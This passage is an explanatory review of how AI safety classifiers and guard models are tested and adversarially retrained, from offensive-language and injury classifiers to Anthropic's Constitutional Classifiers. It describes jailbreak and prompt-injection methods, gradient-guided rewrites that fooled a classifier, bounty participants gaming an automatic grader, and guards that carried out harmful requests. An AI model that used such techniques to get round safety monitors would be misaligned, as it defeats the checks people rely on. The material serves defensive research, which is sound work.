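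Contamination can inflate a guard's score on public prompts, but it doesn't explain a very low score on new ones. To measure its effect, a tester could write new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on the new ones. A guard that had overfitted to the style would do equally well on both, and fail only when the style changed. Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in both age and style, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The size of the drop and the change in style make overfitting or greater difficulty at least as plausible as contamination.

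Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop. One published example of a new attack is a reasonable question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, but they could have shared too broad an idea of harm. Still, at least 80 of the 135 new prompts would have to be harmless for Qwen3Guard to have caught 90% of the truly harmful ones.

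A guard's verdict can also depend on more than the prompt's content. When Young reworded the guards' instructions, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Two guards, Granite Guardian 3.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety, sometimes carried out a harmful request instead of classifying it. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that five of nine small guard models changed some verdicts as inputs grew longer.

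### Specialist language and unfamiliar harms

Researchers can test guard models on unfamiliar vocabulary separately from unfamiliar tactics. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. One request is for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk.

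On the prompts in Choi and colleagues' test, WildGuard had an F1 score of 84.4%, Llama Guard 3 had 71.1% and ShieldGemma had 17.3%. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.5%, probably because its original categories include neither fraud nor bad professional advice. ExpGuard, the guard that Choi and colleagues trained on a mixture of general and specialist examples, scored 93.3%.

A version of ExpGuard trained without the specialist examples still scored 85.3%, which is a more informative result. The model had evidently learned something about harmful requests that carried over to technical language it had rarely seen. This is only limited evidence of correct extrapolation, because the general training data probably included most of the same kinds of harm, such as fraud and dangerous advice, in everyday language.

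The way the researchers built the test could also have made it easier. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts to fit a risky scenario, while the harmless ones were Wikipedia articles turned into instructions, so a guard might tell them apart by style without understanding the terms. A better test would compare a request to hide haircuts from investors with a request to explain haircuts to them. The labels may need checking too, since experts reviewed only the finance portion. One request labelled harmful is about arbitrage betting, which the researchers themselves say is not always illegal.

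Choi and colleagues also disguised harmful requests using known jailbreak methods. Llama Guard 3 and Nvidia's Aegis-Guard flagged some of the disguised requests more often than the originals. The researchers suggest that the guards detected the form of a jailbreak but missed the technical meaning of the request. If so, the flags were correct but were triggered by the disguise rather than the harmful content. Disguising harmless requests in the same way would test this, because a guard that reacts to the disguise would flag those too.

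Zheng and colleagues tried to test a guard model, RSafe, on new categories of harm. RSafe takes a list of prohibited categories and reasons about a text before classifying it. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 examples, rewarding correct classifications, and tested it on WildGuardTest, a dataset they had not trained it on. RSafe's F1 score was 77.2%, the same as Llama Guard 3's. RSafe scored higher on prompts written to evade safeguards (66.8% against 60.9%) and lower on plain ones (84.5% against 87.2%).

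RSafe's F1 score rose to 82.3% when the researchers replaced its list of categories with the one WildGuardTest uses. The accuracy and F1 figures for the two types of prompt imply that it caught about 76% of harmful prompts, up from 66%, and wrongly flagged about 6.5% of harmless ones, up from 3.6%. Changing the written policy helped considerably without retraining, but part of the gain came from flagging more text overall.

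Zheng and colleagues describe this as generalization to emerging categories of harm. Their two examples concern private information and misinformation. They say RSafe's original categories lacked both, but those categories include "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information) and "Misinformation & Manipulation". The first example is also strange, because the dataset labels a request for Superman's home address as a privacy violation. The experiment shows that RSafe can work with a new dataset and a reworded policy, but not that it can detect a kind of harm absent from its training.

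A proper test would leave privacy out of both the training data and the policy, as the experiment on toxicity classifiers would leave out threats. Martin and Roger's monitor is better evidence that guards can extrapolate to new kinds of harm, because it learned only from cyber harm but also began to flag chemical harm.

### A shortcut shared between classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined what happens inside guard models when they fail, which the preceding tests of generalization do not show. It studied four safety classifiers from the BERT family. Independent searches against them converged on a small set of neurons. The researchers identified the text features these neurons responded to and used those features to write readable examples that also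 misled Nvidia's NemoGuard models, which are about ten times as large.

If separate searches keep depending on the same few neurons, the classifier probably has a particular weakness that they all find, such as a feature it learned to treat as strong evidence of safety. Chance is unlikely to explain the overlap, because two searches that each depended on 10 neurons chosen at random from 3,000 would share an average of only 10 × 10 / 3,000 ≈ 0.03 neurons.

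Convergence alone does not show where the weakness came from, because all the searches used the same method. That method may favour whichever neurons affect the score most, even if their influence is an accident of one training run. The effect on NemoGuard makes an accident less likely. Nakkiran's constructed quirks, for example, almost never fooled a newly trained network. A feature that misleads both small classifiers and much larger ones more likely reflects something they both learned, either from similar safety data or from the ordinary text used to train their base models.

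Different guards may share safety data, because developers often reuse the same public collections. For example, versions of Nvidia's Aegis dataset were used to build ExpGuard, RSafe and LLaDA-Guard. Shared data can reduce the extra protection gained from running two guards in sequence. If each guard misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks because they learned the same shortcut.

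## Feeding failures back into training: offensive-language and injury classifiers

Adding a second safety classifier does not fix a shortcut that both classifiers rely on, so developers have to repair the classifiers themselves. The usual method is adversarial training, often over several rounds of attack and retraining. Three projects did this with human attackers, for classifiers that detect offensive messages, hate speech and descriptions of injury.

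### Offensive messages from crowdworkers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, began with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would pass but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points and had two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and the workers attacked the new version. After three such rounds, the researchers had workers write offensive replies to a conversation instead.

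| Round | Workers' average score out of 5 | Messages that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% |
| 4 (replies in a conversation) | 2.89 | 76.8% |

The share of messages reported to get through in round 4 is inconsistent with the reported average score of 2.89. If a share p of messages gets through, a worker with two tries per point should average 5 × (1 − (1 − p)²). This gives 1.7 for round 3, close to the reported 1.60, but 4.7 for round 4. A score of 2.89 would mean about 35% of messages got through. By either figure, the new kind of attack undid much of the progress.

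Retraining on attack messages improved the classifier more than retraining on ordinary offensive messages did. The researchers also collected 3,000 messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier, and retrained a separate copy on those. On attack messages from the first three rounds, this copy had an F1 score of 41.8%, compared with 67.6% for the classifier retrained on attacks. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with under 3% of the attacks. Attackers relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world.

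On the original Wikipedia comments, F1 fell from 83.4% to 78.0% because precision dropped from 85.3% to 71.4%, even though recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. For every 100 offensive comments, the retrained classifier would catch 86 instead of 82, but it would also flag about 35 harmless comments instead of 14. The copy retrained on ordinary messages would flag 18 harmless comments. A likely reason for the drop in precision is that every attack message was offensive and the harmless examples added alongside them came from friendly small talk, so the classifier saw few harmless messages that resembled the attacks.

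### Hate speech in contrasting pairs

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had attackers write harmless texts as well as hateful ones. Their first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Over four rounds, the attackers, twenty trained annotators, tried to make this model and its successors pass hateful text and flag harmless text. From the second round on, half the entries were copies of other entries, edited just enough to reverse the correct label. An annotator might replace the name of an ethnic group with "the local council", or negate an attack on Muslims.

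The project produced 41,255 entries. The table shows how often each round's entries fooled the classifier in use at the time. The last column shows how closely annotators agreed on the labels for the unedited entries (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

| Round | Entries | All errors | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged | Agreement |
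|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% | – |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 0.815 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.52 |

The fall from 54.7% to 27.7% is hard to interpret. Annotators could see the classifier's verdicts when they wrote original entries but not when they edited them, so half the entries in the later rounds were weaker attacks. But the annotators also became more skilled, and from round 3 they took inspiration from real hate sites. The share of hateful entries that the classifier missed did not improve after round 2.

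Comparing the successive classifiers on the same test avoids this problem. On the round 4 test set, the original classifier had an average F1 score of 60.9% across the two labels. Retraining on round 1 left the score at 60.9%, adding round 2 raised it to 74.8%, and adding round 3 raised it to 76.0%. A classifier trained on round 2 alone scored 74.9%, compared with 52.4% for one trained on round 1 alone, although round 1 was slightly larger. The most obvious difference between those rounds is round 2's contrasting pairs, but its annotators also worked from a list of known weaknesses. Half of the round 4 test set also consists of such pairs, which favours classifiers trained on them.

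Results on HateCheck were similar. After the first retraining, the classifier got 91% of HateCheck's hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, which was worse than before. The final classifier got 95% and 93%. These scores probably overstate the gain, because the list of weaknesses used in round 2 overlaps with what HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues' main results don't include a test on the original public datasets, so they don't show whether the classifier lost accuracy on ordinary text, as Dinan and colleagues' classifier did.

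### Keeping injuries out of stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set a much higher standard in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They wanted a classifier that would almost never miss, because they were preparing for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

The injury task was deliberately simple. A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes one more. The classifier rejects the new sentence if it introduces an injury or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts, including illness and death. Most people can recognise an injury, and a fairly small model (304 million parameters) could learn the task reasonably well.

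The classifier could be very strict because the language model could always write another sentence if one was rejected. The filter threw out any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.002 probability of containing an injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless sentences. Even so, readers comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

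The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 story passages, then attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed.
- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients, which are likely to affect the score most. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible substitutes from another language model, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

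The tool combines automatic word substitution with a person who can check that the passage still describes an injury. The three attacks supplied 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. The researchers added them one set at a time and removed an equal number of ordinary passages, so that all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

Contractors then attacked the baseline and the final classifier again. The table shows the average time they took to find each failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

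| | Baseline | After training on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to find a passage that fooled the classifier in both conditions. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses existed before the retraining.

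The ordinary test, which contained 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of them injurious, showed no improvement. The baseline missed 2 of the injurious passages, and the three retrained classifiers missed 3, 2 and 2. With so few misses, the test could not have revealed even a halving of the true miss rate, which would have lowered the expected number from 2 to 1, a difference well within chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving with separate samples, the researchers would have needed about 55,000 injurious passages, or more than two million passages in all. The test does provide good evidence that retraining did no serious harm on ordinary text, since misses stayed rare and false alarms stayed between 24.5% and 27.8%.

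### Time to find a failure as a measure

The time to find a failure remains informative when a random test has run out of errors to count. It also corresponds to something a defender cares about, the effort an attacker must spend. If finds come at a steady rate, with an average of τ minutes between them, the chance that an attacker finds at least one within T minutes is

1 − exp(−T/τ)

When τ is 26 minutes, someone who works for eight hours can expect to find about 18 failures. For a 90% chance that a 40-hour attack turns up no failures, τ would have to be about 380 hours. The doubling that Ziegler and colleagues measured is real progress, but it is small compared with their goal.

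The measure depends on who is attacking and what they know. Ziegler and colleagues controlled for this by randomly assigning contractors to a different classifier each day without telling them which it was. They divided total time by the number of finds, so a contractor who used one trick ten times counted as having found ten failures. A severed hand also counted the same as a vague hint that someone had once died. One researcher rated the severity of ten finds per classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The finds against the retrained classifiers seemed milder, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and there was only one rater.

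### Why direct injuries still got through

Some severe failures seem to have survived training, although the milder finds had suggested that the worst were gone. The paper's appendix describes a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The rest of the sentence is a long, irrelevant list about ships and specialists. One of the researchers found the passage with the tool in about an hour. A later find of the same kind took about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

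The contractors had rarely produced anything so blatant. They were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury ambiguous. Most of their passages therefore involved indirect injuries, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier learned from those and had few examples of an obvious death surrounded by distracting words, the kind of passage the researcher found by searching in a different way.

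The team later identified other causes. They had retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing tactics that a newer version might have resisted. The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it passed more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites, most of which were injurious. It caught such passages only because the threshold actually used was so low. The team concluded that their original account of the project had been too positive, but they attributed the poor result partly to their own choices and did not take it as proof that the method fails.

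Nobody measured how long it took to find a direct injury that the baseline missed, so it is unclear whether adversarial training made these failures rarer.

### From a find to a repair

Before retraining on a failure, a builder should have someone other than the attacker label it, because attackers have an incentive to see success and successful attacks are often borderline. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed to be injurious, but the final labels marked just 46% of the handwritten training examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious. In later tests, pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of attacks. Agreement among Vidgen and colleagues' annotators also fell as the attacks became subtler. None of these projects retrained on unchecked labels for comparison, so they didn't measure the benefit of checking.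 The closest evidence is that carelessly labelled synthetic text made OpenAI's moderation model worse.

The next task is to find out what caused the error. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) improved on the simple minimal pair by adding a control. The researchers made two new versions of a harmless prompt, one with a word common in attacks and one with an unrelated technical term of similar length. If only the attack word causes a refusal, the builder knows that the word itself is the cause, not the awkwardness of an inserted term. In language models trained to resist prompt injection, a single attack word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while the control terms did not.

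The same approach can explain why an attack gets through. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) studied Laya, a model that reads a text such as a support ticket and chooses one of several named options. Laya is not a safety classifier, but people can hijack it in similar ways. A planted command that named no option hardly affected its choice (5% success, compared with 2% for an unrelated word). A sentence that named an option succeeded 32% of the time, even when it negated that option. The attack therefore worked through the option's name rather than the command, so training Laya to ignore phrases like "ignore your instructions" would have addressed the wrong feature. The three projects with human attackers did not run tests like these before retraining, so there is no direct evidence of how much finding the cause first improves the retrained classifier.

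The new training data should include both harmful and harmless examples with the suspect feature, as OpenAI's contrasting templates did. The clearest evidence comes from *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a guard model against an automatic attacker that disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the guard passed after training on different data.

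| Harmless training data | Everyday questions | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and plain | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Plain only | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The two reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one, but Qi and colleagues point out that they may simply flag more prompts of every kind. Counting only caught attacks would still have favored them. The right mixture may depend on the guard. The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to whichever label the current guard tends to get wrong, and reversing that adjustment made the retrained guard worse.

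Finally, the builder should retest on ordinary text and with a kind of attack not used in training. Dinan and colleagues' fourth round shows why the kind of attack must be new, since a team that stopped after the third round would have thought its classifier nearly secure. New attackers help too. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier did well on round 2 entries when the same annotators had written the training and test data, but substantially worse when other people had written the test data. Guard models' performance dropped similarly on Young's newly written prompts. Automatic attacks do not fully replace human attackers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) lists regular human red teaming among the lessons of running guards in practice.

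Ming and colleagues describe most of this cycle in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. Their system looks for clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations that the guard may be misjudging, and people confirm whether each cluster is a real threat. Language models then write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless, and check the labels against a description written for that threat. For gambling, the harmful examples ask for help gambling and the harmless ones discourage it. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. That is a good record for repairing known failures, but it doesn't show how the guard would handle a new threat before it is repaired.

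### Does retraining only patch examples?

A classifier can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without learning what makes them harmful. The Redwood team suspected that this explained much of their result. Their classifier may have learned to flag the odd phrasing that the rewriting tool produced, without getting better at detecting injuries.

In the training data for the injection defences that Li and colleagues studied, the attack usually comes late in the prompt. They gave a defended version of Llama 3 two harmless exam questions in one prompt, and it refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The undefended model refused 4% of the second questions. The defended model had apparently learned that text near the end of a prompt is dangerous. A model that relies on this pattern can do very well against attacks like those in its training data, but the pattern does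 not hold in general.

More training on the same data won't fix this. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a small injection and jailbreak detector that scored well on its own data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. Extra training raised F1 by 0.023, while removing some of the data sources had lowered it by about 0.16, so the variety of the data mattered far more than the amount of training.

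Retraining often helps against attacks the classifier has not seen. Several studies have tested this. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers four families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and leaves one family out of training at a time. *AgentRedBench* (2026) does the same with three types of attack on AI agents that use business software. In *RvB* (2026), an automatic attacker and a guard take turns improving over four rounds, so the attacks are new but not from a separate family.

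| Study | Attacks absent from training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and P | Planted sentences with new wording | 33% | 3% |
| Khan and P | Invisible and look-alike characters | 25% | 20% |
| Qi and colleagues | Whole families of jailbreak | 54% | 26% |
| *RvB* | The attacker's latest attempts | 100% | 55% |
| *AgentRedBench* | One type of attack on agents | – | 11–18% |
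| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | One family of leakage attack | – | 0.02% |

How well a repair works against new attacks seems to depend mostly on how closely they resemble the old ones, though pure memorisation can't explain these results. The near-perfect result comes from a narrow task in which every attack has the same goal. Khan and P's two rows come from the same retrained model, which had learned to resist planted sentences in general. It gained little against a different set of character tricks, even though its training had included some character edits. An attacker who used those tricks instead of sentences could still make it lose 20% of its correct answers.

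Averages like these also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. After retraining, a typical planted string from the unseen families succeeded against Laya on about 5% of items. Khan and P then considered an attacker who could try 34 strings on each item and keep the best, and success rose to 58%. It would have been 1 − 0.95³⁴, or 83%, if the strings had worked independently, but they tended to succeed on the same items.

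Continuing to attack a classifier during training seems to fix its failures more generally than training it on a single batch of examples. Qi and colleagues compared their guard, which faced fresh attacks during training, with one trained on the same number of examples from a fixed set of attacks by the strongest version of the attacker. Their guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, and the other caught 89.6%. In their test on unseen families of jailbreak, a guard whose attacker never acquired new strategies let 49% through, compared with 26% for the full method. Contrasting pairs address the objection more directly, by removing the shortcut from the training data.

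Retraining on new examples is not enough to fix some failures. In the fourth round of Dinan and colleagues' study, workers attacked a classifier that read each reply without the conversation before it. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but cruel as an answer to someone who asks about hurting themselves. After the researchers retrained the classifier on such replies, still without the conversation, its F1 on held-out replies reached 59.0%. When they changed it to read the conversation as well, F1 rose to 66.4%.

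## Constitutional Classifiers: when a failure calls for a new design

Dinan and colleagues' classifier wasn't reading the conversation, and more training data could not fix that. The same problem later appeared in a much larger system. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude language models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and a year later Anthropic had changed what the classifiers read.

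The classifiers' main target is the universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. A novice attempting a long technical process would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong, so one leaked answer matters much less than a method that works almost every time. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps. They assume that a novice with an unguarded model completes each step with a probability of 0.95. The guarded model gives a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise a partial one, which is enough to complete the step half the time:

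0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice can't ask again after a failure, so it probably overstates the protection. The researchers present it only as an illustration.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's classifiers learn from two lists of rules in plain English, which together form the "constitution". In the version for chemical weapons, one list forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising certain restricted chemicals. The other permits harmless requests, such as explaining school chemistry or the chemistry of cooking. It also permits harmful requests on other subjects, such as how to run a Ponzi scheme, because this classifier is meant to detect only one kind of harm.

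A version of Claude trained to answer any request writes questions that cover the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A filter removes any refusals. The researchers then augment the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which changes the wording but should preserve the label. For the first prototype, they also used automated red teaming, in which a language model read descriptions of known jailbreak methods and wrote new attacks.

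They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the reply as Claude writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop a reply partway through. In a test of about 10,000 attacks on a later version, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.2% of the attacks some harmful information appeared before the reply stopped.

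### Why permitted topics help catch forbidden ones

Sharma and colleagues measured the value of the permitted list by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, keeping only a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including the examples improved robustness to attack by more than 40%.

Training on harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful text, because the researchers set each classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. Suppose a classifier was trained on few harmless questions about chemistry and scores some of them as high as 0.8. Its threshold has to be above 0.8, so an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on more of these questions lowers their scores to 0.4, the threshold can drop to 0.5 and the classifier catches the attack. Too little harmless data led to false alarms in Qi and colleagues' guards, but with the false alarm rate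 held fixed, it leads to missed attacks instead.

The researchers also removed one part of the permitted list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful requests on other subjects, and harmless requests on other subjects. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both the input and output classifiers. A builder therefore can't rely only on harmless examples that resemble the forbidden ones.

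Training examples close to the boundary can make a classifier worse if their labels are unreliable. Automated red-teaming data had improved the prototype's performance, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the later version's training data because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden topics and made the labels noisy.

### The first attackers

Anthropic tested the prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

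None of the 113 jailbreak reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant's reports together answered six. The result showed that classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of attack. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the result did not show that classifiers could be this robust at a threshold people would tolerate.

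The test also exposed flaws outside the classifiers. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had exploited the grading, much as automatic attackers hack a reward. A language model awarded points for specific pieces of information, so a long, rambling answer could earn a high score without being very useful. Some participants had also reworded questions until they looked innocuous. Like Lal and colleagues' rewritten comments, these questions may no longer deserve their original labels.

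At first, no one had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic has since acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers did.

### New disguises for a familiar harm

The later version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a longer list of permitted topics. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose methods and disguises they had kept out of the augmented training data. The guarded system refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

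This is good evidence that the system can recognise a harm it was trained on when the prompt is disguised in a new way. It doesn't show that the system extrapolates correctly to new kinds of harm, because every attempt concerned chemical weapons, the subject of the training data. The test was also less demanding for the output classifier, which did better on the withheld attacks than on the others. The researchers had withheld ways of disguising prompts, but the replies to those prompts may have resembled the replies in training. They also suspected that many of the new disguises made Claude's replies worse and stranger, and so easier to spot.

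The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The burden was heavier on scientists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so the researchers attributed the problem to limited understanding of chemistry.

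### What a one-sided classifier cannot learn

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that further testing found failures in which the harm is apparent only to someone who reads the prompt and the reply together. In these cases the classifier never receives the information it needs, unlike in failures caused by a spurious trigger or a gap in the training data.

Take two prompts, A and B, and two replies, C and D, which occur in these combinations.

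| | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt A** | Harmless | Harmful |
| **Prompt B** | Harmless | Harmless |

To block the harmful exchange, a system with separate classifiers has to flag either prompt A or reply D. Flagging A also blocks the harmless exchange of A and C, and flagging D also blocks the harmless exchange of B and D. No setting of the two thresholds blocks only the harmful exchange.

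Extra training data doesn't help, because the best score an output classifier can give is

P(harmful | reply)

If reply D is harmless in 999 of 1,000 conversations, the probability that it is harmful is 0.001. More examples will make the classifier's estimate of that probability more accurate, but the estimate will still be the same for the harmful conversation as for the other 999. A misinformation detector that receives a claim without evidence has the same limitation.

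Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt by itself. As Claude writes, it then scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the rest of the reply so far. This required no special training, because the standard input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. The redesign also meant that a larger model checked replies than before, and it raised the cost of the safeguards by half.

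### Thirteen failures against two

Anthropic paid attackers to test both systems with eight forbidden questions. It counted a serious failure when an attack got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the old system (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand).

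Counts this small leave a lot of room for chance. If failures turn up independently at a steady rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. An exact 95% interval excludes rates so high that a count this low would have had less than a 2.5% chance, and rates so low that a count this high would have had less than a 2.5% chance. For two failures, the upper limit on the expected number μ is the solution of

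e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025

which is μ = 7.22. Dividing by 226 gives 0.032 per thousand queries. The lower limit is μ = 0.24, or 0.001 per thousand. The table applies the same method to all four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Costs are relative to the old design.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand (95% interval) | Real traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
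| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The interval for the exchange classifier contains the whole interval for the old system. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, 15 failures would still split at least this favourably for the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. Anthropic would have needed about 2.5 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved failure rate.

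Pooling the three newer systems, which all read whole exchanges, gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If their failure rate were the same as the old system's, a result at least this favourable would occur less than 5% of the time. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave attackers more guidance. An attacker who finds a promising method may also produce several failures in a row, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the Poisson intervals indicate.

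The time attackers spent also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own account. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. Because this comparison again relies on a single event, the argument about prompts A and B is stronger support for reading both sides of an exchange than the counts are. A more direct test would be to run both systems on the same recorded exchanges, including many that are recognizably harmful only when the prompt and response are read together.

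### Reading the model's activations

The exchange classifier used a lot of compute because a fairly large model had to read every conversation. Anthropic first reduced the compute by having a smaller classifier read everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. A flag from the first stage leads only to a second check, as in OpenAI's two-stage system, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage.

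The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While Claude processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The probe multiplies each activation a by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A high z means the conversation looks harmful. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

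Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead weighted the error at token t in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the token's score, so that training concentrates on the tokens that look most harmful. A token with a score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token couldn't trigger a flag. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using them together worked best.

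They tested the probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work had not been used in training. The best probe, which read every layer, let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and nearly as well as the larger one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly.

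This is probably because the probe makes different mistakes. The two separate classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than the probe and the larger classifier did. The probe was trained on a subset of the same examples, so the difference probably comes from its input. It uses Claude's internal representation of the text, while a separate classifier has to form its own. This suggests that giving two classifiers different inputs can reduce the overlap between their errors, even when they share training data.

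The test was limited because the attackers had not been trying to fool a probe. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair of classifiers using the same data they tested them on, although equal weights did almost as well. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### The final system and its expert attackers

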